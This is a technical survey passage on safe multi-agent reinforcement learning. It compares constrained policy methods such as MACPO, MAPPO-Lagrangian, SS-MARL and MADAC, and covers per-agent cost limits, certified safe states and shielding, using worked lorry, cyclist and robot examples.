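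Gu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0065 for simulated walking robots and 0.001 for simulated robot arms. With $\delta=0.0065$, an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability can raise the probability of one of them from 0.5 to about 0.557 in an update. This step is small, but the fixed radius is still roughly 260 times the 0.000025 that the theoretical algorithm would allow in the previous section's example.

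The average divergence can also stay small when an agent's behaviour changes a lot in a rare state. Suppose an agent visits some state once in every 200 steps and changes its behaviour only there. If its probability of choosing a particular action in that state rose from 50% to 98%, the average divergence would still be below 0.0065. This matters for safety because dangerous situations are often rare.

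Even with the other agents fixed, the known guarantee is too weak to be useful at these settings. The single-agent bound by Achiam and colleagues allows a cost to exceed its limit by about $1{,}129\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.09.

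The practical version omits the other agents' limits, a separate problem that better estimates wouldn't solve. It has nothing in place of the theoretical radius, which was meant to protect those agents, although the bound behind the radius was flawed.

### The recovery step

Sometimes no permitted change brings an agent within its limit, or the approximations produce a policy that breaks it. The agent then ignores reward for that turn and takes a recovery step,

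$$x=-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which lowers its own estimated cost as much as the radius allows. The factor $\alpha$ shortens the step if necessary. Gu and colleagues argue that an agent can easily recover a feasible policy because each update is small.

That argument overlooks costs that another agent keeps raising. Suppose the lorry and the cyclist run practical MACPO from $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with the shared reward $p+q$, exact estimates, full-length steps and $\delta=0.0065$:

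| Round | $p$ | $q$ | Lorry's cost (limit 0.5) | Cyclist's cost (limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In the fourth round, the cyclist chooses a step that would be safe if the lorry's policy stayed fixed, but the lorry updates its policy too, and the cyclist exceeds its limit. To get back within the limit, the cyclist would have to lower $q$ by about 0.12 in the next round, but the radius allows only 0.056. The cyclist keeps taking recovery steps while the lorry, still well within its own limit, goes more and more often. The recovery steps also lower the lorry's cost, which makes it easier for the lorry to stay within its limit. The pair approaches $(1,\,0)$, the same unsafe outcome as when each agent is penalised only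 for its own cost.

A recovery step can also directly push another agent over its limit. At the narrow bridge from the earlier example, a car incurs a cost of 1 if it waits or if both cars go, and each car's limit is 0.8. Suppose car A goes 27% of the time and car B 28%. A's cost is 0.806, slightly over the limit, and B's is 0.796. With the same $\delta$, a full recovery step takes A to about 32%. This lowers A's cost to 0.77 but raises B's to 0.81, so B is now over its limit.

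The recovery steps also slow learning. Zhao and colleagues say that MACPO's updates often become infeasible, so the algorithm undoes updates and wastes samples.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained problem with a penalty, so agents avoid the computationally intensive calculations with the matrix $H$. It also replaces the trust region with clipping, a technique from proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that discourages large policy changes but does not prevent them. Each agent divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one and gains nothing from pushing this ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2. For example, if an action with probability 0.5 has a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability disappears at 0.6.

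The agents still update in random order, and each has multipliers for its own costs only. In Gu and colleagues' pseudocode, an agent does the following on its turn:

1. It sets its multipliers to zero.
2. It subtracts each cost advantage, weighted by its multiplier, from the team's reward advantage.
3. It takes five gradient steps on its policy, and after each one raises or lowers the multipliers according to its estimated violation.

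Most methods with multipliers carry them over from one round to the next. Here an agent that has broken its limit for a hundred rounds begins the next with no penalty. This would be harmless if the agent solved the penalised problem fully on every turn, but five steps may not be enough. The multipliers' learning rate in the experiments was 0.001. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the measured violation adds at most 0.001 to a multiplier each time, or 0.005 over the whole turn. (A second term, for the effect of the agent's new policy on its own cost, can raise or lower this.)

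The pseudocode also has the agent perform the second step only once, while its multipliers are still zero, so if taken literally, the cost never affects the policy. The experimental settings list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which may be the multipliers' starting value in the actual program. The two readings give very different penalties, so anyone reproducing the method would need to settle this first. *SafeDiSTL* compares itself with a version that resets the multipliers on each agent's turn.

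Gu and colleagues accept that five steps may be too few early in training and suggest taking more. More steps would make each agent better at keeping its own limit, but would not give the lorry any incentive to protect the cyclist.

### The 2021 experiments

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite to test the two methods. The first is the set of walking robots that Aydeniz and colleagues also used. In its 4x2-Ant task, four agents control two joints each. In the second, the agents share control of robot arms that lift objects, stack them, or put a peg in a hole. In the most finely divided version of the peg task, 14 agents control one joint each.

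| Task | What incurs a cost of 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Robot within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppled | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | The same | 1 (10 in an extra test) |
| HalfCheetah | Robot within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | Peg in or too near a forbidden area | 30 |

The experiments compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost: MAPPO, HAPPO (in which agents update in turn) and IPPO (in which each agent learns independently). Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies and soon brought their costs to zero or nearly zero, while the other three largely exceeded the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward, and on the Ant tasks it earned even more than MAPPO. Neither MACPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded HAPPO's reward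 on any task.

These results show that several agents controlling one body can learn to avoid a hazard together. But the agents kept their cost near zero when the limit was 5 or 30, so the experiments don't show that they can make good use of the cost they are allowed. Perhaps avoiding the hazard barely reduced reward in these tasks, or perhaps the methods were too cautious.

The tasks are also a poor test of conflict between agents' limits. In the ant tasks, the cost is 0 if the robot's torso height is between 0.2 and 1.0 and its distance from the wall is at least 1.8 m, and 1 otherwise. Neither this formula nor those for the HalfCheetah and robot-arm tasks have a term for an individual agent, so all the agents in a task receive the same cost as the paper defines it. The paper also lists limits by task rather than by agent, so either every agent is within its limit or none is. Gu and colleagues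 plot one cost curve per task, which is enough if the costs are identical but wouldn't show a difference if the program gave agents different costs.

### Sharing one allowance

A common cost removes one of practical MACPO's weaknesses. If every agent has the same cost and limit, an agent that checks its own limit also checks everyone else's. But the agents can still use the same slack more than once, because each starts from the cost of the old joint policy, regardless of earlier agents' updates. If six agents share a slack of 1, each may choose an update that raises the cost by 1. To first order, the cost then rises by 6, which puts the team 5 over its limit.

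In 2023, Yoshihiro Okawa and colleagues proposed information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO), which deals with this case. As *SafeDiSTL* describes it, the agents update in random order under a shared team cost, and each passes information about its optimisation to the agents that follow. Later agents can therefore account for how earlier updates affected the shared constraint. In the example, the first agent could use the whole slack of 1, and the second would be informed that none was left. The same idea could work for per-agent limits if each agent passed on its effect on every other agent's cost, as the repaired bound in the previous section requires.

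### A simpler update

MAFOCOPS, whose formula for the ideal new policy appears in the previous section, needs neither the matrix $H$ nor a recovery step. In practice, Zhao and colleagues fix $\lambda$, which controls how far the policy moves, and adjust only the multiplier, using the usual rule with a cap. This multiplier persists between rounds, unlike those in MAPPO-Lagrangian's pseudocode. Because of the cap, an agent may stay over its limit if the extra reward exceeds the largest penalty.

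MAFOCOPS partly addresses the problem of rare states. While training the network to imitate the ideal policy, it ignores samples from any state where the network's behaviour has already changed by more than $\delta$, and it stops training for the round once the average divergence exceeds $\delta$. This tends to keep the change small in each state, although training on one state may still alter the network's behaviour in another.

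Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and on simulated robot-hand tasks. They report that it performed better than MACPO and needed less computation. In these tasks too, the agents control parts of the same robot. Each agent's update still takes into account only that agent's own cost, so the lorry at the junction would behave as it does under MACPO.

### Separate robots with separate collisions

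Tests in which each agent has its own body are closer to the problem of per-agent limits. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained simulated robots to reach separate goals without colliding. Their method, SS-MARL, keeps MACPO's update and its theoretical cost bound and adds a network through which nearby robots exchange information. It also extends the recovery step to agents with several limits.

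When an agent breaks more than one limit, it lowers a weighted sum of the costs concerned. If $P_j$ is the amount by which it exceeds limit $j$, the weight is

$$\beta_j=\frac{e^{P_j}}{\sum_{q:\,P_q>0}e^{P_q}}\quad\text{if } P_j>0,\qquad \beta_j=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

An agent that is 2 over one limit and 1 over another gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The weights depend on the units. If a designer records both costs in units a tenth as large, the excesses become 20 and 10, and the second limit gets almost no weight. A limit that the agent currently meets gets no weight, so the recovery step may break it. The weighted sum also leaves out the other agents' limits.

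In the main comparison, each agent could have at most one collision per episode of 100 steps in expectation. Du and colleagues ran 100 test episodes with three, six and nine agents and as many obstacles, all in random positions. The comparison included recurrent versions of MACPO and MAPPO, whose networks have a memory, and InforMARL, which also lets robots communicate but subtracts a penalty for collisions from the reward. The published costs don't come with a unit. Du and colleagues state that SS-MARL met its limit with nine agents, which makes sense only if the costs are totals for the team. On that reading, the averages per agent are as follows, with the percentage of episodes in which every robot reached its goal in brackets:

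| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, one shared network | 0.69 (100%) | 0.69 (93%) | 0.78 (3%) |
| SS-MARL, separate networks | 1.30 (100%) | 1.08 (38%) | 0.94 (0%) |
| InforMARL | 1.31 (98%) | 1.94 (52%) | 1.56 (0%) |
| MACPO, one shared network | 2.57 (87%) | 3.92 (0%) | 4.24 (0%) |
| MACPO, separate networks | 2.68 (10%) | 4.16 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |
| MAPPO | 3.47 (96%) | 2.31 (6%) | 4.23 (0%) |

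MACPO exceeded the limit in every case, by a factor of two to four. This test is more demanding than the 2021 tasks, and MACPO did much worse on it. The difference between MACPO and SS-MARL may come partly from how they process information, since MACPO received the global state as one long list of numbers, while SS-MARL could pick out nearby robots. The gap in costs between the two was small during training, and Du and colleagues don't explain why it widened so much in testing.

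When all robots in SS-MARL use the same network and start in random places, they have no distinct roles, so they should all have the same expected cost. An average of 0.69 then suggests that each robot is within its limit. In the version with separate networks, the robots may behave differently, so up to eight of the nine agents could be over the limit even though their average of 0.94 is below it.

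Du and colleagues also used the network trained with three robots to control up to 96, without further training. More than 90% of episodes succeeded, and each robot had fewer than five collisions on average. These episodes lasted 200 steps, so a robot that kept to the rate allowed in training would have had at most two collisions. An average below five therefore doesn't show that the larger teams stayed within the limit. In two trials with real miniature vehicles, one with three vehicles and one with six, there were no collisions.

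### A comparison from 2026

In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) reran the 2021 methods on seven tasks from SafePO, a collection of safe-learning algorithms and tests, with three seeds per method. Their method, Co2PO, trains each agent to predict whether it will soon incur a cost. If the predicted risk is high, the agent posts its situation and intentions on a shared "blackboard", which the others can read before they act. Patel and Truong average costs over the agents at every step, so the results don't show each agent's violations.

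The next table gives their averages for tasks in which simulated robots had to move at a target speed. The "best safe return" is the highest return at any checkpoint where the average cost was within the budget, and the peak cost is the highest average cost at any checkpoint.

| | Best safe return | Final cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 525 | 855 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 536 | 792 |
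| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

MAPPO has a best safe return of 866 even though its final cost is 525, because it met the budget at some earlier checkpoint. A method can therefore score well on this measure by reaching a good safe policy during training, even if it doesn't end with one. The measure also doesn't reflect how high the cost rises during training. Co2PO had a 7% advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its peak cost was more than a hundred times as high. Patel and Truong present this as a deliberate relaxation early in training, which is acceptable only if the agents train in a simulator.

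The result for the two older methods is more surprising, because in 2021 MACPO's hard constraints had seemed to make its costs more stable than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Here MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice MACPO's return and had far lower final and peak costs. MACPO was also the weaker of the two in the transport tasks in *SafeDiSTL*. This comparison used only three seeds, and the programs may differ from those of 2021, but the evidence now gives little reason to prefer MACPO for its more elaborate treatment of constraints.

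Patel and Truong's results on their second group of tasks, in which agents navigate among hazards, don't support any conclusion about safety. They write that no method met the budget on any of these tasks, yet they list a best safe return for all five methods. HAPPO, which ignores costs, has the highest at 13.0, compared with 10.0 for Co2PO.

### When one agent misbehaves

The experiments so far tested teams in which every agent acts as it has learned to. Disturbing one agent and leaving the others alone can show how much that agent's behaviour affects the team's safety. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with trained teams by slightly altering what some agents observed. In the main test, six agents jointly controlled simulated robot hands that had to turn an object. The table gives the team's total cost when random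 noise was added to the observations of one, two or three randomly chosen agents. WCMASAC and HASAC-Lagrangian are two other safety-aware methods.

| | No noise | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 | 107.2 | 128.8 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 37.4 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Noise in one agent's observations raised the MACPO team's cost by 45%, although individual results varied widely (standard deviation about 30). The MAPPO-Lagrangian team incurred no cost under any of these conditions. Without noise, it also earned more reward than the MACPO team, 619 compared with 526, so it wasn't safe merely because it did less.

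Disturbances chosen to cause harm had a larger effect. They brought the MAPPO-Lagrangian team's cost to 8.3 with one agent disturbed and 21.4 with three. The team's reward stayed slightly above the undisturbed level, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest also comparing the cost the agents predict with the cost they actually incur.

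The proven upper bound on the one-step increase in the team's cost grows with the square of the number of disturbed agents. The measured increases grew more slowly. For MACPO under harmful disturbances, they were about 40, 60 and 64 for one, two and three disturbed agents. The bound allows for the worst interaction between the disturbed agents, and the teams tested evidently didn't come close to that worst case.

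The other agents may also compensate. Zhu and colleagues show that if the team is exactly at its limit and the undisturbed agents' actions affect the cost, those agents can cancel a small increase. This result concerns the team's total cost, so one agent may still end up worse off.

Suppose the lorry and the cyclist are at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with costs of 0.25 and 0.375, and a faulty sensor then makes the lorry go 70% of the time. If the cyclist lowers $q$ to about 0.26, the total cost returns to 0.625. But the lorry's cost is now 0.18 and the cyclist's is 0.44, which is over the cyclist's limit of 0.4.

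Zhu and colleagues report only totals, so their results don't show how much of each increase fell on the disturbed agents and how much on the others. If all the agents in the robot-hand task have the same cost, the increase can't be broken down by agent. A breakdown would be more informative for their simulated road junction with six cars, but there too they report only an average cost per episode. An experimenter could obtain one by disturbing one car at a time and recording every car's cost against its own limit.

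## Learning the states from which a team can stay safe

Where a single crash is unacceptable, agents must stay within their safety limits at every step, so they need to know the states from which they can do this indefinitely. Li and Azizan proposed a method in 2024 that learns these states while the agents learn their task. The exact version keeps every agent within its limits at every step when the team starts from any state the method has found to be safe. The neural-network version does not guarantee this.

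### States that are safe only for now

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a track at their full speed of 2 metres a second and must always stay at least 1 metre apart. A robot that brakes travels 1 more metre over the next second and then stops. When the gap is 2.5 metres, the robots are still within their limit. But even if both brake immediately, the gap falls to 0.5 metres, so no joint policy can prevent a violation.

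At a gap of 3 metres, the robots can stay safe if both brake immediately. If one of them brakes a second late, they travel a combined 4 metres instead of 2 and need a gap of at least 5 metres. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the whole team will do next.

### The safety value of a joint policy

Let $h(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, which is negative when the team breaks the limit. On the track, $h$ is the gap minus 1 metre. If the team starts in state $x$ and follows the joint policy $\pi$, it passes through states $x_0=x, x_1, x_2,\dots$, and Li and Azizan define the safety value of $x$ as

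$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(x_t),$$

the lowest discounted margin along the way. The discount factor $\gamma_h$ lies between 0 and 1. The value is at least zero exactly when the team never breaks the limit. The states for which this holds form the policy's controlled invariant set. A team that starts in this set and follows $\pi$ never leaves it. We call these states certified.

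The value also satisfies

$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=\gamma_h\min\big\{h(x),\ V_h^{\pi}(f(x,\pi(x)))\big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows $x$ when the team takes the joint action $u$. An algorithm can start with any guess for the values and apply this formula repeatedly, and the discount ensures that the guesses converge to the right answer.

*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard single-agent version, which is the smallest margin along the path, with no discount. The table compares the two versions for robots that both brake at once, with $\gamma_h=0.9$.

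| Starting gap | Margins over time | Smallest margin | Li and Azizan's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3, 1, 1, … | 1 | 0 |
| 3 m | 2, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, … | −0.5 | −0.405 |

With the discount, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, because distant positive margins shrink towards zero. The value therefore doesn't measure how much room the robots have left. Distant violations shrink too. For example, a margin of −0.5 fifty steps ahead gives a value of about −0.002. Exact values would still separate such a state from a safe one, but an error of 0.01 in a neural network's output is large enough to hide the difference. Other versions of the formula add a term, $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$, that can give safe states positive values. Li and Azizan leave it out for simplicity and say that their method also works with those versions.

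### Improving one agent at a time

To find a large certified set, each agent learns a safety policy, which ignores reward. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agents start with any safety policies and compute the value of every state.
2. They line up in a random order.
3. In every state, the first agent picks the action that gives the highest value while the others' actions stay fixed. The next agent does the same, taking account of the first agent's new action, and so on.
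4. They recompute the values and return to step 2.

If each of $n$ agents has $C$ actions, this procedure requires $Cn$ evaluations per state, or 50 for ten agents with five actions each, whereas a search over joint actions requires $C^n$.

For example, suppose gaps are whole numbers of metres, robot B always brakes, and robot A brakes only when the gap is 3 metres or less. From a gap of 4 metres, A drives on for a second and the gap falls to 1. A then brakes too late and the gap closes to zero, so the value at 4 metres is $0.9^3\times(-1)\approx-0.73$. Braking at 4 metres would instead leave both robots stationary 2 metres apart, a state with value zero. On its turn, A therefore switches to braking at 4 metres, and that state joins the certified set.

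A round of updates never removes a state from the set. Each agent can always keep its current action, so using the new joint actions for one step and then returning to the old policy never lowers a state's value. Repeating the argument shows that the same is true if the team uses the new actions for two steps, three, and eventually forever. A state certified at the start of a round is therefore still certified at the end. Within the round, a later agent may undo a gain made by an earlier one, because all agents use values computed before the round began.

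The agents don't need a safe starting policy, which is an advantage over the turn-taking methods described earlier. The certified set can start empty and grow.

### Why the set can stop growing too early

The procedure stops when no agent can improve the values by changing only its own policy. Two agents might still be able to enlarge the set by changing theirs together.

Suppose robots A and B are carrying a sheet of glass and are one move from the edge of a step. If both drive on, they go over the edge, with a margin of −1 from then on. If only one stops, the glass twists and breaks, with a margin of −2. If both stop, they are safe for ever, with a margin of 1. The value of the next state is then:

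| | B drives on | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| **A stops** | −1.8 | 0 |

If both safety policies start with driving on, neither robot will change its policy, because stopping alone lowers the value from −0.9 to −1.8. More rounds or a different order would not change this, so the state remains uncertified even though the robots could stay safe by stopping together. If both policies had started with stopping, the state would have been in the set from the beginning.

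Li and Azizan call the final set "a maximal identifiable" controlled invariant set. It depends on the starting policies and the order of updates, and they prove only that no single agent can enlarge it. The method treats all remaining states as unsafe because it can't tell from the values which of them the team could make safe.

Letting two agents update together would solve the problem with the glass. For ten agents with five actions each, trying every pair would take 1,125 evaluations per state instead of 50, and it would still miss cases in which three agents have to change at once.

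In uncertified states, the safety policies are designed to minimize the worst discounted breach, which doesn't always end a breach quickly. Suppose a robot is parked in a forbidden zone with a margin of −1 and could drive out immediately. In the revised version of Li and Azizan's paper, agents compare actions by $\min\{h(x),V_h(\text{next state})\}$. Staying gives $\min\{-1,-0.9\}$ and leaving gives $\min\{-1,0\}$, both of which are −1. Under the tie-breaking rule that Li and Azizan suggest, the robot keeps its current action and stays. In the paper's first version, and in the neural-network version, agents compare only the values of the next states, so the robot would leave.

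### From safe states to safe actions

Robots that never move are usually safe but don't do their job, so each agent also has a task policy, which pursues the team's shared reward. In a certified state $x$, when the others take actions $u_{-i}$, agent $i$ may choose any action in

$$\mathcal{U}_i(x,u_{-i})=\big\{u_i : V_h^{\pi_h}\big(f(x,(u_i,u_{-i}))\big)\ge0\big\},$$

where $\pi_h$ is the joint safety policy. These are the actions that lead to another certified state, from which the team could stay safe by switching to its safety policies. A limit on the whole future becomes a check on the next state. The set plays the same part as an agent's conditional safe set, except that it contains actions for one state instead of whole policies.

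Li and Azizan call the full algorithm multi-agent dual policy iteration. In each iteration:

1. The agents improve their safety policies for one or more rounds.
2. In every state that was not certified before, they copy their safety policies into their task policies.
3. They compute the expected return of the joint task policy and update the certified set.
4. In every certified state, the agents take turns, in random order, to choose the action with the highest expected return from their sets $\mathcal{U}_i$.
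5. In all other states, they copy their safety policies again.

An agent always has at least one permitted action. In a newly certified state, it can keep the action it copied from its safety policy. In a previously certified state, its old task action is still permitted, because the certified set never shrinks and each earlier agent in the round has left the joint action safe.

For example, two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. The team earns 1 if A goes first and 3 if B does, and each robot's safety policy is to wait. If A updates first, it is allowed to go or wait, and it goes. B must then wait. The team earns 1 and can't improve, because B can't go while A is going, and A would lower the reward by waiting.

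The algorithm converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, which here is a constrained Nash equilibrium where agents respect every limit. As in the doorway example, the team may get much less reward than it safely could. The safety result is stronger, because the joint task policy keeps the team safe forever from every certified state. But this depends on all the agents. For example, two robots 3 metres apart are safe only because both will brake. If one robot's brakes fail, the other can't keep the required distance alone.

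### One margin for all the agents

The method uses a single constraint function, but Li and Azizan note that one can merge several safety requirements by taking their minimum. If agent $i$'s own margin is $h_i(x)$, then

$$h(x)=\min\{h_1(x),\dots,h_n(x)\}$$

is at least zero exactly when every agent is within its limit. One agent's slack can't hide another's violation, as it can when a limit applies to the team's total cost. In certified states, the method therefore fully respects per-agent limits.

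In uncertified states, the minimum loses information about individual agents. Suppose one joint action leads to margins of −2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and another leads to −1.5 for both. Maximising the minimum selects the second, which reduces agent 1's violation but puts agent 2 over its limit. Improving the margin of an agent that isn't the worst off also leaves the minimum unchanged. The choice of action may depend on units too, since recording one agent's margin in centimetres instead of metres can change which agent is worst off. For a fixed joint policy, the units don't affect the certified set, which depends only on whether margins are negative. But they can affect which safety policies the agents learn, and so which states are finally certified. In the glass example, if broken glass had a margin of −0.02 instead of −2, one robot would stop, the other would then stop too, and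 the state would be certified.

A designer can recover the lost information by keeping a separate value for each agent. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, use the fact that for a fixed joint policy, the worst margin over all agents and times is the same whichever one minimises over first:

$$\min_t\min_i h_i(x_t)=\min_i\min_t h_i(x_t).$$

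(They reverse the sign, so they take a maximum.) The team's value is then the lowest of the agents' individual values, and each agent can learn its own. This also holds with Li and Azizan's discount.

Finding the best policy for each agent's limit separately and then combining the results doesn't work, however. Suppose a car is following a lorry too closely, and a cyclist has fallen in the road ahead. If the lorry brakes hard, the car hits it, and if it doesn't, the lorry hits the cyclist. One joint policy keeps the car within its limit and another protects the cyclist, but no policy does both. The state is therefore in each of the separately computed safe sets but not in the joint one.

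Researchers call such a region a "leaky corner". *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fundamental obstacle for methods that compute collision avoidance for one pair of robots at a time. Finding these regions without redoing the analysis for all constraints together is an open problem, and analysing every combination of robots takes too much computation. Choi and colleagues instead train agents to keep away from situations in which they would have to avoid several others at once. If an agent still gets close to others, a filter handles the most urgent pair first. In tests with small drones and simulated air traffic, they report fewer conflicts with little added travel time or distance.

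### What the guarantee assumes

Li and Azizan's proofs apply to finitely many states and actions, with exact values and a shared reward. Each agent chooses its action deterministically based on the full state. In the first version of the paper, Li and Azizan stated that the results extend to general compact spaces, which include continuous ones, but in the revised version they claim them only for the finite case.

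The basic method also assumes that the joint action determines the next state. The revised text extends it to random outcomes by using the lowest value among all possible next states, so a state is certified only if the team stays safe with probability one. If at every step a gust of wind has a one-in-a-billion chance of blowing a drone into a wall, the method certifies none of the drone's states, whereas a limit on average cost could tolerate the risk.

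### MADAC and its experiments

Multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC) is the neural-network version. Each agent has one network for its task policy and one for its safety policy, and the team shares networks that estimate returns and safety values. Li and Azizan train all of these networks together because they expect that a safety value learned beforehand would be unreliable in the states that the task policy later visits.

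A robot's joint can apply infinitely many torques, so the agent can't list its permitted actions. MADAC instead penalises low safety values, with a multiplier for each agent. Because these values reflect the worst margin in the team, an agent is also penalised for endangering others, unlike in MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The multiplier weakens the every-step limit, though. It rises when the average safety value over the sampled states is negative and falls when the average is positive. By Li and Azizan's definition, exact safety values are never positive, so the multiplier could never fall if the values were exact. Zhang and colleagues identify the same problem in other methods that use multipliers to forbid all violations. The multiplier keeps growing, the updates become very large, and training becomes unstable. In MADAC, estimates that are wrongly positive can bring the multiplier down, but they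 can also offset the negative values of states that are actually dangerous. Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC doesn't, in general, inherit the strict convergence guarantees.

They tested it on three simulated robots, each divided among agents in two ways:

| Robot | Agents | Limits at every step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | Torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
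| Walker2D | 2 with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | Torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 with 4 joints each, or 4 with 2 | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, cosine of tilt at least −0.7, no collision with the walls |

The reward was mainly for moving forward quickly, so the speed limits conflicted directly with the task. The comparison included MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two methods that ignore safety, HAPPO and HASAC, each run with five seeds. Li and Azizan report the results as training curves, without a table of final numbers.

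HAPPO and HASAC broke the limits heavily on all six tasks. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few violations or fewer. On HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC, but on Walker2D and Ant it broke the limits more often. MACPO did worst overall and struggled to avoid violations even on HalfCheetah. Early in training on HalfCheetah, however, MACPO had fewer violations than MADAC, which learned to run fast before it learned to keep to the speed limit. MADAC is therefore unsuitable for learning on a real robot without further protection.

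Some of MADAC's advantage in reward may come from the algorithm it is built on. MADAC extends HASAC, which got much higher rewards than HAPPO on the Ant tasks, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian belong to the same family as HAPPO. A version of HASAC with an ordinary cost multiplier would have been a fairer comparison. Li and Azizan also took the settings for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian from Gu and colleagues, who had tuned them for different limits.

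As in the 2021 tasks, every limit applies to the robot's body as a whole. The experiments therefore test using a minimum to combine different kinds of limit, such as height and speed, but not to combine the limits of different agents.

### Every-step limits in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues avoid the growing multiplier in their method, Def-MARL, by setting a ceiling $z$ on the cost of the task, such as the time it takes. For each $z$, the agents learn a joint policy that minimises

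$$\max\{\text{worst violation},\ \text{task cost}-z\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, the team can stay within every limit at a task cost of at most $z$. The agents then look for the smallest such $z$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they can do so in a distributed way. Because $z$ is subtracted from the cost rather than used as a multiplier, a large $z$ doesn't make the updates larger. Each agent has its own limit and needs only its own observations and messages from other agents.

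In eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious comparison method and performed as well as the most aggressive one, using the same settings throughout. In two tasks with real drones, including one in which two drones had to keep a moving target in view, it always completed the task without safety violations. Conventional planning methods sometimes got stuck or behaved unsafely.

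Comparisons with MADAC would help show which approach works better, but in October 2026 *SafeDiSTL* still used MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, both from the 2021 work, as its published safety-aware baselines.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* measures the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run. This suits per-agent limits better because other agents' spare margins can't offset a single agent's violation. But in a team of ten, a share of 90% could mean that each agent fails in one run out of ten, or that the same agent fails every time.

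## Fixing each agent's safe actions in advance

A designer can avoid the interaction between updates by giving each agent a set of permitted choices such that every combination of them is safe. The agents can then learn in any order, or all at once, without knowing one another's policies, costs or slack. But this rules out some safe combinations, because the set of all safe combinations is rarely a product of separate sets.

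### Caps at the junction

Suppose the lorry may go without waiting with probability at most $P$, and the cyclist with probability at most $Q$. Both costs rise with $p$ and $q$, so the most dangerous permitted policy is $(P,Q)$. The caps are safe if

$$P(1+Q)\le0.8\quad\text{and}\quad PQ\le0.5.$$

Caps of 0.5 and 0.6 satisfy both conditions. If the two agents share the reward $p+q$, each moves directly to its cap and together they earn 1.1, regardless of which agent updates first.

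These caps cover 54% of the jointly safe set, and no pair of caps covers more than 72%. No pair can allow both $(0.667,\,0.2)$ and $(0.4,\,1)$, because it would also allow $(0.667,\,1)$, the unsafe policy that the two agents reached by updating at the same time. Nor can an agent use any allowance the other leaves unused. If the lorry goes only 20% of the time, it would be safe for the cyclist to always go, but its cap still limits it to 60%.

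Fixed caps can still allow the best policy. Caps of 0.4 and 1 allow the best safe reward of 1.4, while caps of 0.8 and 0 allow only 0.8. The designer therefore needs some idea of where the best policy lies before the agents start learning. Changing the caps later also requires coordination. To go from $(0.5,\,0.6)$ to $(0.4,\,1)$, the lorry must come down to 0.4 before the cyclist's cap goes up.

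### From a central shield to local masks

Shields apply the same idea to single actions, for limits that must hold at every step. A central shield lists the joint actions in each state that leave the team able to stay safe forever. It can permit every safe combination, but some component has to check all the agents' choices before they act. Agents that act separately each need their own list of safe actions, called a mask.

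In the previous section's doorway example, the team earns 3 if robot B goes first and 1 if robot A does. The central shield forbids only the joint action in which both go. If each robot's mask contains only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait for ever. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) introduce the problem with a game of this form in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

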